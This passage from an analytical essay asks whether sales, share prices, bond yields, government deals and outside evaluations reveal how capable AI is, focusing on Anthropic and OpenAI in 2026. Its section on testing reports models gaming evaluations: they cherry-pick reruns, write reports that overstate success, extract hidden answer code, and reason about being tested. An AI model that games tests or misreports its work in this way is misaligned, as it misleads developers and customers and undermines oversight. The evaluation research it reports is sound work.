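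The government could have done more harm than that small share suggests. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply Anthropic's computing power and sell Claude through their cloud marketplaces, are all Pentagon contractors. Hegseth's broadest order, taken literally, would have required them to stop dealing with Anthropic. A federal court ruled that order unlawful, so Anthropic's independence depended on judges as well as customers.

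The government needed Anthropic too. In May, while its lawyers defended the designation in court, officials were trying to work out how to use the company's Mythos model against cyber threats, Axios reports. The two sides were still discussing Mythos when the California court ruled in August.

Other companies had reason to worry about how the government would treat them. TechNet (2026) and three other technology trade groups told the appeals court that the designation created risks for federal procurement in general. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the trade groups and Anthropic are right, some companies may avoid defense work, and those that want it may be less willing to tell the Pentagon what their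 models can't do.

### Who would pay if an AI company failed

CNAS warns that an AI provider could become "too big to fail" if it dominated part of the market, meaning that its collapse would do so much damage that the government would feel obliged to save it. Such a rescue would involve the government more deeply than any of its present contracts do.

The sums are already large enough to make this a reasonable worry. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October filing listed $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Augment describes a reported chip lease of about $36 billion, kept off Anthropic's balance sheet, which bankers were dividing among several lenders. If Anthropic couldn't pay, the companies that built and financed its data centers would lose money too, and they might ask the government for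 help even if Anthropic did not.

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that a government "backstop" could help finance AI infrastructure, but then said that OpenAI was not seeking one. Altman also said the company did not want government guarantees for its data centers. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, saying that the United States had at least five major frontier labs and that others would replace any that failed.

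Sacks's argument works well for the failure of one badly run company. It is less convincing if several labs get into trouble together because they all misjudged demand in the same way, as the telecom companies did. The government has also shown that it will take shares in a technology company it considers strategic. In August 2025 it agreed to acquire about 10 percent of Intel, the struggling American chipmaker. Anthropic's prospectus mentions nationalization, or government ownership of the company, as a risk.

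Public support could also come through insurance. Nolan reports that Anthropic has warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI accident. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957 and limited how much plant operators would have to pay after an accident. A similar law for AI would transfer some of the risk to the public even if the government bought no AI.

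A guarantee makes investors less careful about forecasts. Suppose the backers of a data center will gain $10 billion if demand for AI is as high as expected and lose $10 billion if it is not. If the government promises to cover a share g of the loss, they break even when the chance of success is

p = (1 − g) / (2 − g)

Without a guarantee, backers who stand to gain as much as they could lose need a 50 percent chance of success to break even. If the government covers 80 percent of the loss, they need only about a 17 percent chance. Backers who expect a rescue but have no guarantee will also accept lower odds, though not as low, because they can't be sure the money will come.

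Talk of national security could then bring back the incentives that led to exaggerated claims about weapons. A lab that wanted a guarantee would have to persuade a fairly small group of officials, and it would probably tell them that AGI is near and that China will build it first if American funding runs out. Those officials could not test the claim, and taxpayers would pay if it were wrong. A lab would need this argument most when its sales were disappointing, which is also when outsiders would have most reason to doubt its forecasts.

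The small government share of sales is good evidence that this has not happened yet. A lab that earns nearly all its money from businesses and consumers gains little from telling officials what they want to hear, and it has to keep improving its products whatever it tells them. Anthropic gave up its Pentagon contracts to keep two restrictions, which a company dependent on government revenue could hardly have done.

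But the government's share of sales counts only what the government buys. A loan guarantee that lowered the interest rate on $100 billion of debt by two percentage points would save a lab $2 billion a year, which is more than the combined ceilings of the four July 2025 agreements. None of that saving would count as revenue from the government. If Congress offers such support, it could require shareholders and lenders to take the first losses. That would preserve some of the market's discipline, because they would still have a reason to question the forecasts.

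## What sales and share prices reveal about AI capability

Customers who can leave and investors who can lose money both have reason to check an AI company's claims. But customers are judging whether a product is worth its price, and investors are judging whether the shares will rise. Neither group is trying to measure how capable the models are. Capability affects both judgments, as do competition, budgets and interest rates.

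### From use to productivity

Customer behavior is stronger evidence that a product is useful when it is harder to explain any other way. People may use a free product only out of curiosity, and they may first pay for one only because they expect it to be useful. That expectation can be wrong, as it was when hospitals bought Watson. Renewals and the growing spending of Anthropic's existing customers are better evidence than free use or first purchases.

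A business that renews its AI subscription doesn't know what its staff would have done without AI. Researchers can find out with a randomized trial, by randomly assigning which tasks people do with AI. A gain in such a trial is stronger evidence that AI helps than a renewal is, at least for the people and tasks studied.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomized trial at METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used a code editor called Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterward believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but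 they took 19 percent longer with it. Because they believed AI had saved them time, they would have had reason to renew their subscriptions even though it had slowed them down.

By contrast, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier trial with 96 Google engineers, in which AI cut the time needed for a complex task by about 21 percent. METR's developers knew their own code very well, which probably left AI less to add.

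Both trials tested models that are now old. METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2024 | 96 | −21% | wide |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
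| METR, late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| METR, late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means developers finished sooner. Both of the late-2025 ranges include zero, so the trial alone doesn't establish that AI helped. But METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the developers and tasks that gained most from AI were often missing from the trial. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

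METR called the result an unreliable guide to AI's current effect. The refusals are still informative, because developers turned down paid work of their own choosing rather than give up AI. They may have misjudged how much it helped, as the developers in the first trial did, but mistaking 20 hours for two would be a very large error.

In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected the figure to reach 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial.

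Company records avoid the problem of self-assessment but have one of their own. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this implies each researcher's output more than doubled, though some colleagues disagree. A common economic model shows what the disagreement depends on:

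output = code^c × other work^(1 − c)

Here c is the importance of coding in the whole job. If c is one third and the other work stays the same, eight times as much code doubles the output. But if AI writes twice as many lines to do the same thing, useful code increases only fourfold, and output rises by about 60 percent. Kwa assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before AI, which is hard to check from outside the company.

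The gains are still hard to see across the whole economy. The Overshoot, an economics newsletter, puts recent US productivity growth only slightly above its 2004 to 2019 trend. AI has added more visibly to total output, but mainly because companies are building data centers, which count toward output when they are built, even if they are never used. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) cites an estimate that AI investment provided about a fifth of the 2.2 percent growth in US output in the year to the end of 2025.

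The productivity figures are a weak test because AI sales are still small next to the economy. Anthropic and OpenAI were together selling at a pace of about $118 billion a year in late 2026, or 0.4 percent of US output. If customers gained three times what they paid, and all of them were American, the gain would be a little over 1 percent of output. Spread over two or three years, that gain could easily be too small to distinguish from the effects of other things on productivity.

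### OpenAI's slowdown

OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn of 2026 may show what happens when a lab's products disappoint. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, relays the same Wall Street Journal report as Forlini and adds that revenue had grown 50 percent between the second and third quarters. At that rate, annualized revenue of about $50 billion would have reached roughly $65 billion by the end of November. OpenAI's own target works out at about $62.5 billion. Annualized revenue hardly moved, so growth seems to have stopped rather suddenly.

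The Journal's sources largely blamed GPT-6.2, but that model came out too late to explain October. Better products from Anthropic and Google could explain both months.

Customers may also have reached their budget limits. Insiders told the Journal that customers had not increased their spending, which could happen even if they liked the product. But Anthropic's sales do not appear to have stalled, as they should have if businesses in general had grown tired of paying for AI. One outside estimate of its sales for the end of October was well above its third-quarter pace, and Mowshowitz thought that month that its growth was probably picking up again.

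Alternatively, the annualized revenue figure itself may be misleading. According to Landymore, OpenAI calculates it from active subscriptions and a projection of how much customers will use its products, so a more cautious projection could flatten the figure even if no customers left. OpenAI told Forlini that the pace of its sales to businesses had doubled in the third quarter. If those sales kept growing in the autumn, its consumer sales must have fallen.

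Competition is the explanation that best fits both companies' figures, although Anthropic's fourth-quarter accounts will be better evidence than an outside estimate. If so, customers turned away from a product they thought was worse than others on sale, but that comparison doesn't measure how capable it was. One early tester "genuinely hated" parts of GPT-6.2 and preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for coding, yet was amazed by how well OpenAI's software could operate a computer. A lab's new model can be more capable than its last one and still sell less if a rival has improved faster or made something more pleasant to use.

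### What a human-level worker would earn

If sales depend partly on capability, low sales should count against the claim that AI is already as capable as people. Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, makes this argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He defines AGI as AI that could completely automate about 95 percent of knowledge-work jobs. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so businesses would readily spend trillions on AI that could do the same work. He wrote that the labs' revenue was too low by a factor of about 10,000 and concluded that their models were nowhere near as capable as human workers.

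Patel's estimate of a gap of four orders of magnitude was probably too large even then. A ten-thousandth of $20 trillion is $2 billion, and Anthropic alone earned $4.6 billion in 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI now earn a combined $118 billion a year at their current pace. If "tens of trillions" means between $20 trillion and $50 trillion, knowledge workers earn between 170 and 420 times as much. Patel also expected the labs to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030, and the combined annual pace of Anthropic and OpenAI passed $100 billion in 2026.

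The two companies would have to double their sales about four more times to reach even $2 trillion a year. But Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in the year to September 2026, so the argument could become much weaker within a few years. It could also keep its strength if growth slows at the other labs, as it has at OpenAI.

Even a true AGI might earn much less than the people whose work it could do. The labs' revenue would be

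revenue = W × a × k

where W is what knowledge workers earn, a is the share of their work that AI actually does, and k is the price of AI as a fraction of the pay it replaces. Suppose W is $30 trillion. If AI does half the work at a fifth of the cost, the labs earn $3 trillion a year. If it does a tenth of the work at a twentieth of the cost, they earn $150 billion, which is not much more than they earn now. Patel therefore has to show that neither a nor k could stay that low once AGI was on sale.

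Many economists would expect AI sales to stay low for some time. CNAS reports that they point to earlier technologies, which spread slowly and unevenly. Patel calls this explanation "cope". He borrows a reply from the researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy right away. Patel thinks AI workers should fit in even faster, because they could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. An employer also takes a risk with each new person it hires, but it could test one AI worker and then make as many copies as it needed.

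The comparison with immigrants is good but incomplete. An immigrant usually fills a job that already exists, with a manager, a contract and responsibility for mistakes. A company that wanted AI to do half its work would first have to redesign the jobs and decide who is responsible for mistakes, which could take years even with a perfect AI. However, METR had trouble finding programmers who would still work without AI. People seem to adopt it quickly where it is good enough, which supports Patel's argument.

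A shortage of computing power could also explain why the labs don't sell more, but a shortage would normally push prices up. *Random thoughts while gazing at the misty AI Frontier*, a blog post by the investor Gil, describes labs as increasingly limited by computing power, and CNAS counts chips and data centers among the physical limits on growth. If AI could replace a professional and there were only enough chips for a few million copies, businesses would bid up the price until it approached a professional's pay. The shortage would lower a and raise k. Anthropic was instead cutting prices in the third quarter of 2026. That is odd for a seller of scarce human-level labor, although cheaper ways to run its models could also explain the cuts.

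The strongest reply to Patel's argument is that if several labs sell AGI, they will undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of running it, however much its work is worth. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) cites research showing that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, cost 70 to 90 percent less to use than closed models of similar ability. Patel himself expects competition among the labs to stay fierce, which weakens his argument.

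If competition kept AGI cheap, the benefit would go to customers, and output per worker would rise very quickly. A gain of 1 percent might not show up in national statistics, but the effect of a technology doing a large part of all office work almost certainly would. So far, US productivity is growing only slightly faster than usual.

Patel's argument is therefore good evidence that nobody is selling AGI, by his definition, on a large scale today. It is much weaker evidence about what a lab has not released. CNAS notes that AI companies can use their models internally instead of selling them, and Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company's core plan is to use AI to improve its own AI. A lab could use its best model for research that brings in no revenue for a year or more.

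Patel has a better argument on that point, which is that the labs pay for custom training exercises to teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. An AI that could learn on the job, as people do, would not need separate training for each program. Patel takes this spending as a sign that the labs don't expect to have such an AI soon.

### Why a share price can't give the odds of AGI

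Shares ought to reveal more about the future than sales do, because their price depends on profits that a company has yet to earn. Suppose an AI company will be worth A if AGI arrives and N if it does not. Leaving aside interest and risk, its value today is

V = pA + (1 − p)N

where p is the chance of AGI. It follows that

p = (V − N) / (A − N)

Suppose a company is worth $1.75 trillion and would be worth $10 trillion with AGI. If it would be worth $1.2 trillion without AGI, its share price implies about a 6 percent chance of AGI. If it would be worth only $0.5 trillion without AGI, the implied chance is about 13 percent. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody can observe what the company would be worth in either future, so two investors could agree on the share price while one thinks AGI is twice as likely as the other does.

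Small changes in share price also change the answer a lot. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at its offer price in November, according to Landymore. Forlini reports that the shares were 45 percent above that price on 4 December, which makes the company worth about $2.2 trillion.

| Value today | Implied chance of AGI if worth $1.2 trillion without it | Implied chance if worth $0.5 trillion without it |
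|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion | 3% | 11% |
| $1.75 trillion | 6% | 13% |
| $2.2 trillion | 11% | 18% |

On the assumptions in the middle column, the implied chance of AGI more than tripled in about two weeks. It is much more likely that investors changed their minds about Anthropic's ordinary business or wanted to own a famous new stock. The company's value with AGI is just as uncertain. If it is worth $1.75 trillion today and would be worth $1.2 trillion without AGI and $50 trillion with it, the implied chance of AGI is about 1 percent.

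The formula also does not account for the possibility that people care more about money in one future than in another. Chen (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve, reports having no idea whether AI would take over an economist's whole job within six years. If it did, technology shares would probably rise, so owning them would partly make up for the lost pay. Investors who think this way will pay more for AI shares than the odds alone justify. If they value a dollar twice as much in a future with AGI, the 6 percent in the table means they actually believe the chance is about 3 percent. If they value it half as much, because AGI would make everyone rich, they actually believe the chance is about 12 percent.

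In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi looked at 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Neither the S&P 500 nor the shares of Nvidia, which sells chips to several labs, moved consistently around those dates. This doesn't prove that investors ignore capability, because they may have expected each improvement and paid for it in advance. But an outsider could not have learned how good a model was by watching Nvidia's share price.

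The amount that companies invest in AI is also hard to interpret. Wachter and Wachter calculate that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $381 billion in 2025, and that the companies' forecasts for 2026 total about $755 billion. The 2026 figure is about 2.4 percent of US output, compared with a peak of about 1.5 percent in the telecoms boom. They calculate that AI would have to become about 2.7 times as productive as before for the investment to break even. They estimate that AI would add between 5 and 58 percentage points to economic growth by 2030, depending on whether further leaps follow.

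The upper end of that range depends on an assumption, chosen partly to match industry forecasts, that each further leap has a 50 percent chance of happening per year. The calculation is a good way to work out what the executives must believe, but it assumes they are right and can't test that assumption. Someone who had applied it to the telecom companies in 1999 would have concluded that internet traffic would soon grow far faster than it did.

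### The argument from interest rates

Interest rates may be a better guide because they depend on the whole economy instead of one company's profits. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that rates would rise if investors expected very powerful AI soon, whether they thought it would make everyone rich or kill everyone. A person who expects to be far richer in ten years has little reason to save today, and neither does a person who expects to be dead. If people save less, borrowers have to offer them more. In a simple version of the theory,

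r = d + x + γg

where r is the interest rate after inflation, d is people's ordinary impatience, x is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its appeal as people get richer. If γ is 1, an extra percentage point of expected growth raises the interest rate by one point.

In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin gives the 30-year interest rate after inflation as 2.75 percent, the highest in 20 to 25 years but well within historical norms. He and his coauthors have in mind economic growth of around 30 percent a year, and if investors were confident of that, the rate would be far higher. In the blog post that became the paper, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years or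 financial markets are badly wrong about it.

There is a third possibility, which is that investors think it fairly likely but far from certain. Suppose there is a chance q that, before a bond pays out in h years, AI has either killed everyone or made people so rich that the payment no longer matters to them. The bond is then worth a fraction q less than it otherwise would be, and its yearly interest rate rises by about

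−ln(1 − q) / h

A 10 percent chance adds only about 0.35 percentage points to the rate on a 30-year bond. A 50 percent chance adds 2.3 points, and a 90 percent chance adds almost 8. Nobody could pick out 0.35 points in a rate that also depends on inflation, government borrowing and central banks. A rate of 2.75 percent is hard to reconcile with near certainty, but it is easily compatible with a 10 percent chance. Halperin likewise claims only that markets are not predicting an AI revolution with any great confidence, and he says it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected growth of 5 percent.

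Rates may also respond less than the theory implies, or even fall. Wachter and Wachter find that the AI boom they model would raise the safe interest rate by only about half a percentage point, because people save more when the future is very uncertain. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI automates most work and lifts growth from 2 percent to 11 percent a year, yet the safe rate falls to nearly zero. In models like this, the gains go mostly to people who own shares, while people who rely on safe bonds expect to have less to spend and so want to save more.

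That objection is serious, because the simple theory assumes everyone shares equally in the growth. An investor who expected AI to bring in enormous profits and put most people out of work might buy both Nvidia shares and government bonds. High share prices and moderate interest rates would then be consistent with a belief that AGI was close.

### Bond yields around model releases

The level of interest rates has many causes, so Andrews and Farboodi looked at how rates changed around model releases. They measured yields on US government bonds (the return a buyer gets at the current price) from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after, then compared the results with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years.

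Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. The drop began before the release and lasted about six weeks. To find out what investors might have learned, Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus, a website where people predict when the first general AI will arrive. The forecast date moved closer around 17 of the releases and further away around 13. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 releases where the date moved closer, which suggests that investors may have been reacting to news of faster progress.

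Yields fell after the releases, the opposite of what Chow and colleagues would predict. On the simple theory, each release made investors expect consumption to grow about 0.05 percentage points a year more slowly, or made them think that extinction or unlimited wealth was about 0.1 percentage points less likely each year. It is hard to see why impressive new models would have either effect. Maresca's model could explain the fall, since good news about AI can lower yields there. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* proposes instead that investors expect AI to raise tax revenue and make the government's debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi say that their data can't distinguish between the explanations.

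The pattern also surprised Andrews and Farboodi (2025). In an earlier version of *Pricing Transformative AI* that covered only 2023 and 2024, they wrote that they had expected unusually large movements in yields, up after some releases and down after others. Instead, they found movements of ordinary size, mostly downward. The newer version covers more releases, and its result passes many of their checks, but leaving out certain combinations of two or three dates can make the result statistically insignificant.

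Björkegren's study of 47 models, 23 of them open-weight, raises a bigger doubt. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one, so the average effect across all models was close to zero. Open models may spread the gains from AI more widely, which could explain the difference, but Björkegren acknowledges that the release dates may just have coincided with other news.

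He also calculates that the original estimates, added together, would mean the 2023 and 2024 releases had pushed long-term yields 1.5 percentage points below where they would otherwise have been. Since yields averaged about 4.25 percent, that is a very large effect for a series of product announcements.

Björkegren then checked whether yields responded differently to better models. He found that the response did not differ meaningfully with how highly users rated a model, how close it was to the best one available, or whether forecasters moved their predicted date for AGI earlier. The last finding conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's, and their newer study covers a longer run of closed releases. But even if they are right that investors respond to the pace of progress, bond yields don't seem to respond differently to a very capable model than to a mediocre one.

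## Whether outsiders can check what AI companies claim

Outsiders can directly test anything an AI company sells, while sales and bond yields are only indirect evidence of what a model can do. If testing exposes false claims better than private money does, a company that keeps its best model to itself deserves some of the suspicion people have of secret weapons, no matter how many customers it has.

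Someone who doubts a claim about a released model can pay for access, give the model the same problem many times and publish the failures. Nobody outside the government could do any of this with a classified weapon such as the A-12. The Airborne Laser's problems were public, but GAO's auditors still had to rely on the program's own tests because they couldn't fire the laser themselves.

### Answers that anyone can check

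Some claims about AI are easy to check because outsiders can verify the model's answer without the model. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

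The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, after four checks. Experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same file. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves Mathlib's statement and not a different one. Finally, several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted every step. Two of those checkers have been proven unable to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

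Sutherland (2026), a mathematician at MIT, listed his results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* on the day of the release. All 175,187 modules had compiled without errors, and one independent checker had accepted the full proof in less than 28 minutes. He ran these checks with Anthropic's own Claude Code, which is less of a concern because many other people had also checked the proof.

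The hypothesis is therefore true, whatever anyone thinks of Anthropic. The checks can't show how much of the proof came from Claude and how much from Alpöge, so outsiders have to rely on his account.

Anthropic's other well-known result of that autumn concerned the origin of the "seeds" in a US standard for digital signatures adopted in 2000. These numbers determine which elliptic curves (the mathematical objects behind the signatures) people should use. The National Security Agency supplied the seeds without saying where they came from (Anthropic, *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, 2026). Some people suspected that the agency had chosen them to create a backdoor. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reports that an employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude, which solved it in under 30 minutes. The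 seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that started from the time on a computer's clock.

Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, describes writing his own version of the method to verify the claim. He had announced a reward for the answer three years earlier. The check is convincing because a wrong method would almost never produce the right numbers. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 2^26 seconds, and the published seeds on Valsorda's list all appear within the first 2^13 attempts after some starting second. The method can therefore produce about 2^39 candidates, while there are 2^160 possible seeds of the same length. A wrong method of this size would hit a particular published seed with a probability of about

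2^39 / 2^160 = 2^−121

Valsorda found no good explanation for why the method yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published. But he calculates that even if the agency had chosen the starting time deliberately, it would have had barely 30 bits of freedom, or about a billion options. The attack that worried people most would have required 70 bits.

Outsiders could confirm where the seeds came from, but they couldn't give the same problem to the same model. They have to ask Anthropic how capable that internal version of Claude was and how many other problems it failed to solve.

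### Testing the models themselves

Epoch AI, a research group, tested two models that were already on sale, and its results were a disappointment for anyone expecting AI to take over AI research soon. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test of whether a model can invent a training method as good as a recent human one. They chose a technique called SDPO, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, because neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper that introduced it. Each model received 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips, a strong existing method to improve on, and no internet access. Epoch then measured each model's gain as a share of the human gain:

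share = (model's score − starting score) / (SDPO's score − starting score)

On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent. But it made training much slower, and when Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time, the share fell to 15 percent. Even that small improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not help.

Both models had written reports that implied success. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of σ, the best of ten runs of a useless method will average about 1.5σ above its true score. In its own notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol didn't mention them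 in its own. A customer who trusted either report would have thought the model had invented something useful.

Epoch tested only one kind of invention, and notes that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier. It tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. Astra scored highest after partly rebuilding SDPO, and Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up. Neither fully solved the task, even without having to invent the method. Once a model has been trained on the paper, the test measures memory and engineering more than invention. Evaluators can avoid this problem by keeping a test private, but then other outsiders can't repeat it.

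The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found a much stronger result in a hacking test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The network's design had also gone through a security review, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The models had to break in without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with an unrelated fault stopping its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests in AISI’s Most Challenging Cyber* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

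Twelve successes out of 12 is good evidence of a high success rate on this network. If the chance of success in each run were below about 78 percent, the chance of 12 in a row would be below 5 percent.

The result has limits as a guide to real attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI also ran the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off. Ordinary customers can't do that, so they could not have repeated the test, and AISI's finding depended on special access as well as a commercial release. But AISI could publish the finding, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their defenses now.

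### Tests that the seller chooses

A company that tests its own model can emphasize the results that suit it. SecurityWeek reports that GPT-6 Astra earned a perfect score in OpenAI's own testing on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI concluded that the model needed more safeguards before release. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, also found a sharp improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, but some of its tasks were still too hard for Astra.

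| Difficulty of Irregular's challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

These results don't contradict OpenAI's, because the tests measure different abilities. Irregular's results show that Astra had improved a great deal but still failed more than half of the hard challenges. Someone who saw only ExploitBench might have thought that Astra had almost no limits as a hacker, because a perfect score can't show where a model's ability ends.

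AI models can also find ways around a test, a problem that testers of lasers and other weapons don't face. METR (2026) encountered this when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. As a result, the time-horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating.

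| Treatment of the cheating | Estimated time horizon | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It also saw the model reason about being in an evaluation. A model that can detect a test could behave better during it than in actual use, which could mislead its developers as badly as everyone else. METR was partly reassured because Sol's misbehavior was so easy to see. It would worry more if a later model seemed well behaved, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

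### What evaluators inside the companies can publish

Outsiders can study an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access. METR's June 2026 evaluation of Sol took place under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR says that these teams checked only for confidential information and that its conclusions didn't change. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on nonpublic information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

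Both companies offered more in the autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced that METR staff would receive access similar to an employee's. Six of them moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four evaluators.

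| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | METR | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each evaluator |
| Publication | No company veto | Independent, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove sensitive information | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

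Anthropic's terms seem better for finding unexpected problems, because an evaluator who has to agree on a scope in advance may never look where the problems are. OpenAI's arrangement relies less on the judgment of one organization, though Anthropic also works with other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasizes that Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing its conclusions.

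A company can use its right to redact to withhold important evidence. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first large study under the new terms. It examined how much AI is speeding up AI research inside Anthropic, which is among the most useful things to know when judging whether AGI is near. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster.

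METR could tell readers when a conclusion depended on redacted evidence, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers of the Navy's reports on the A-12 got no such warning. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second expert might reach a different conclusion from it. No other outside expert can examine that evidence without Anthropic's permission.

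Some critics doubt that METR can check what AI companies claim. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026), SE Gyges wrote that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic, and dependent on access that the company can withdraw. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

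The objection about authority is the strongest, because Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Social ties are a weaker reason to dismiss METR's findings, because METR has published several results that embarrassed AI companies, including the 2025 trial in which AI slowed programmers down. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. If other people can repeat a test, they have less need to trust the first evaluator.

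### Government testing and confidential safeguards

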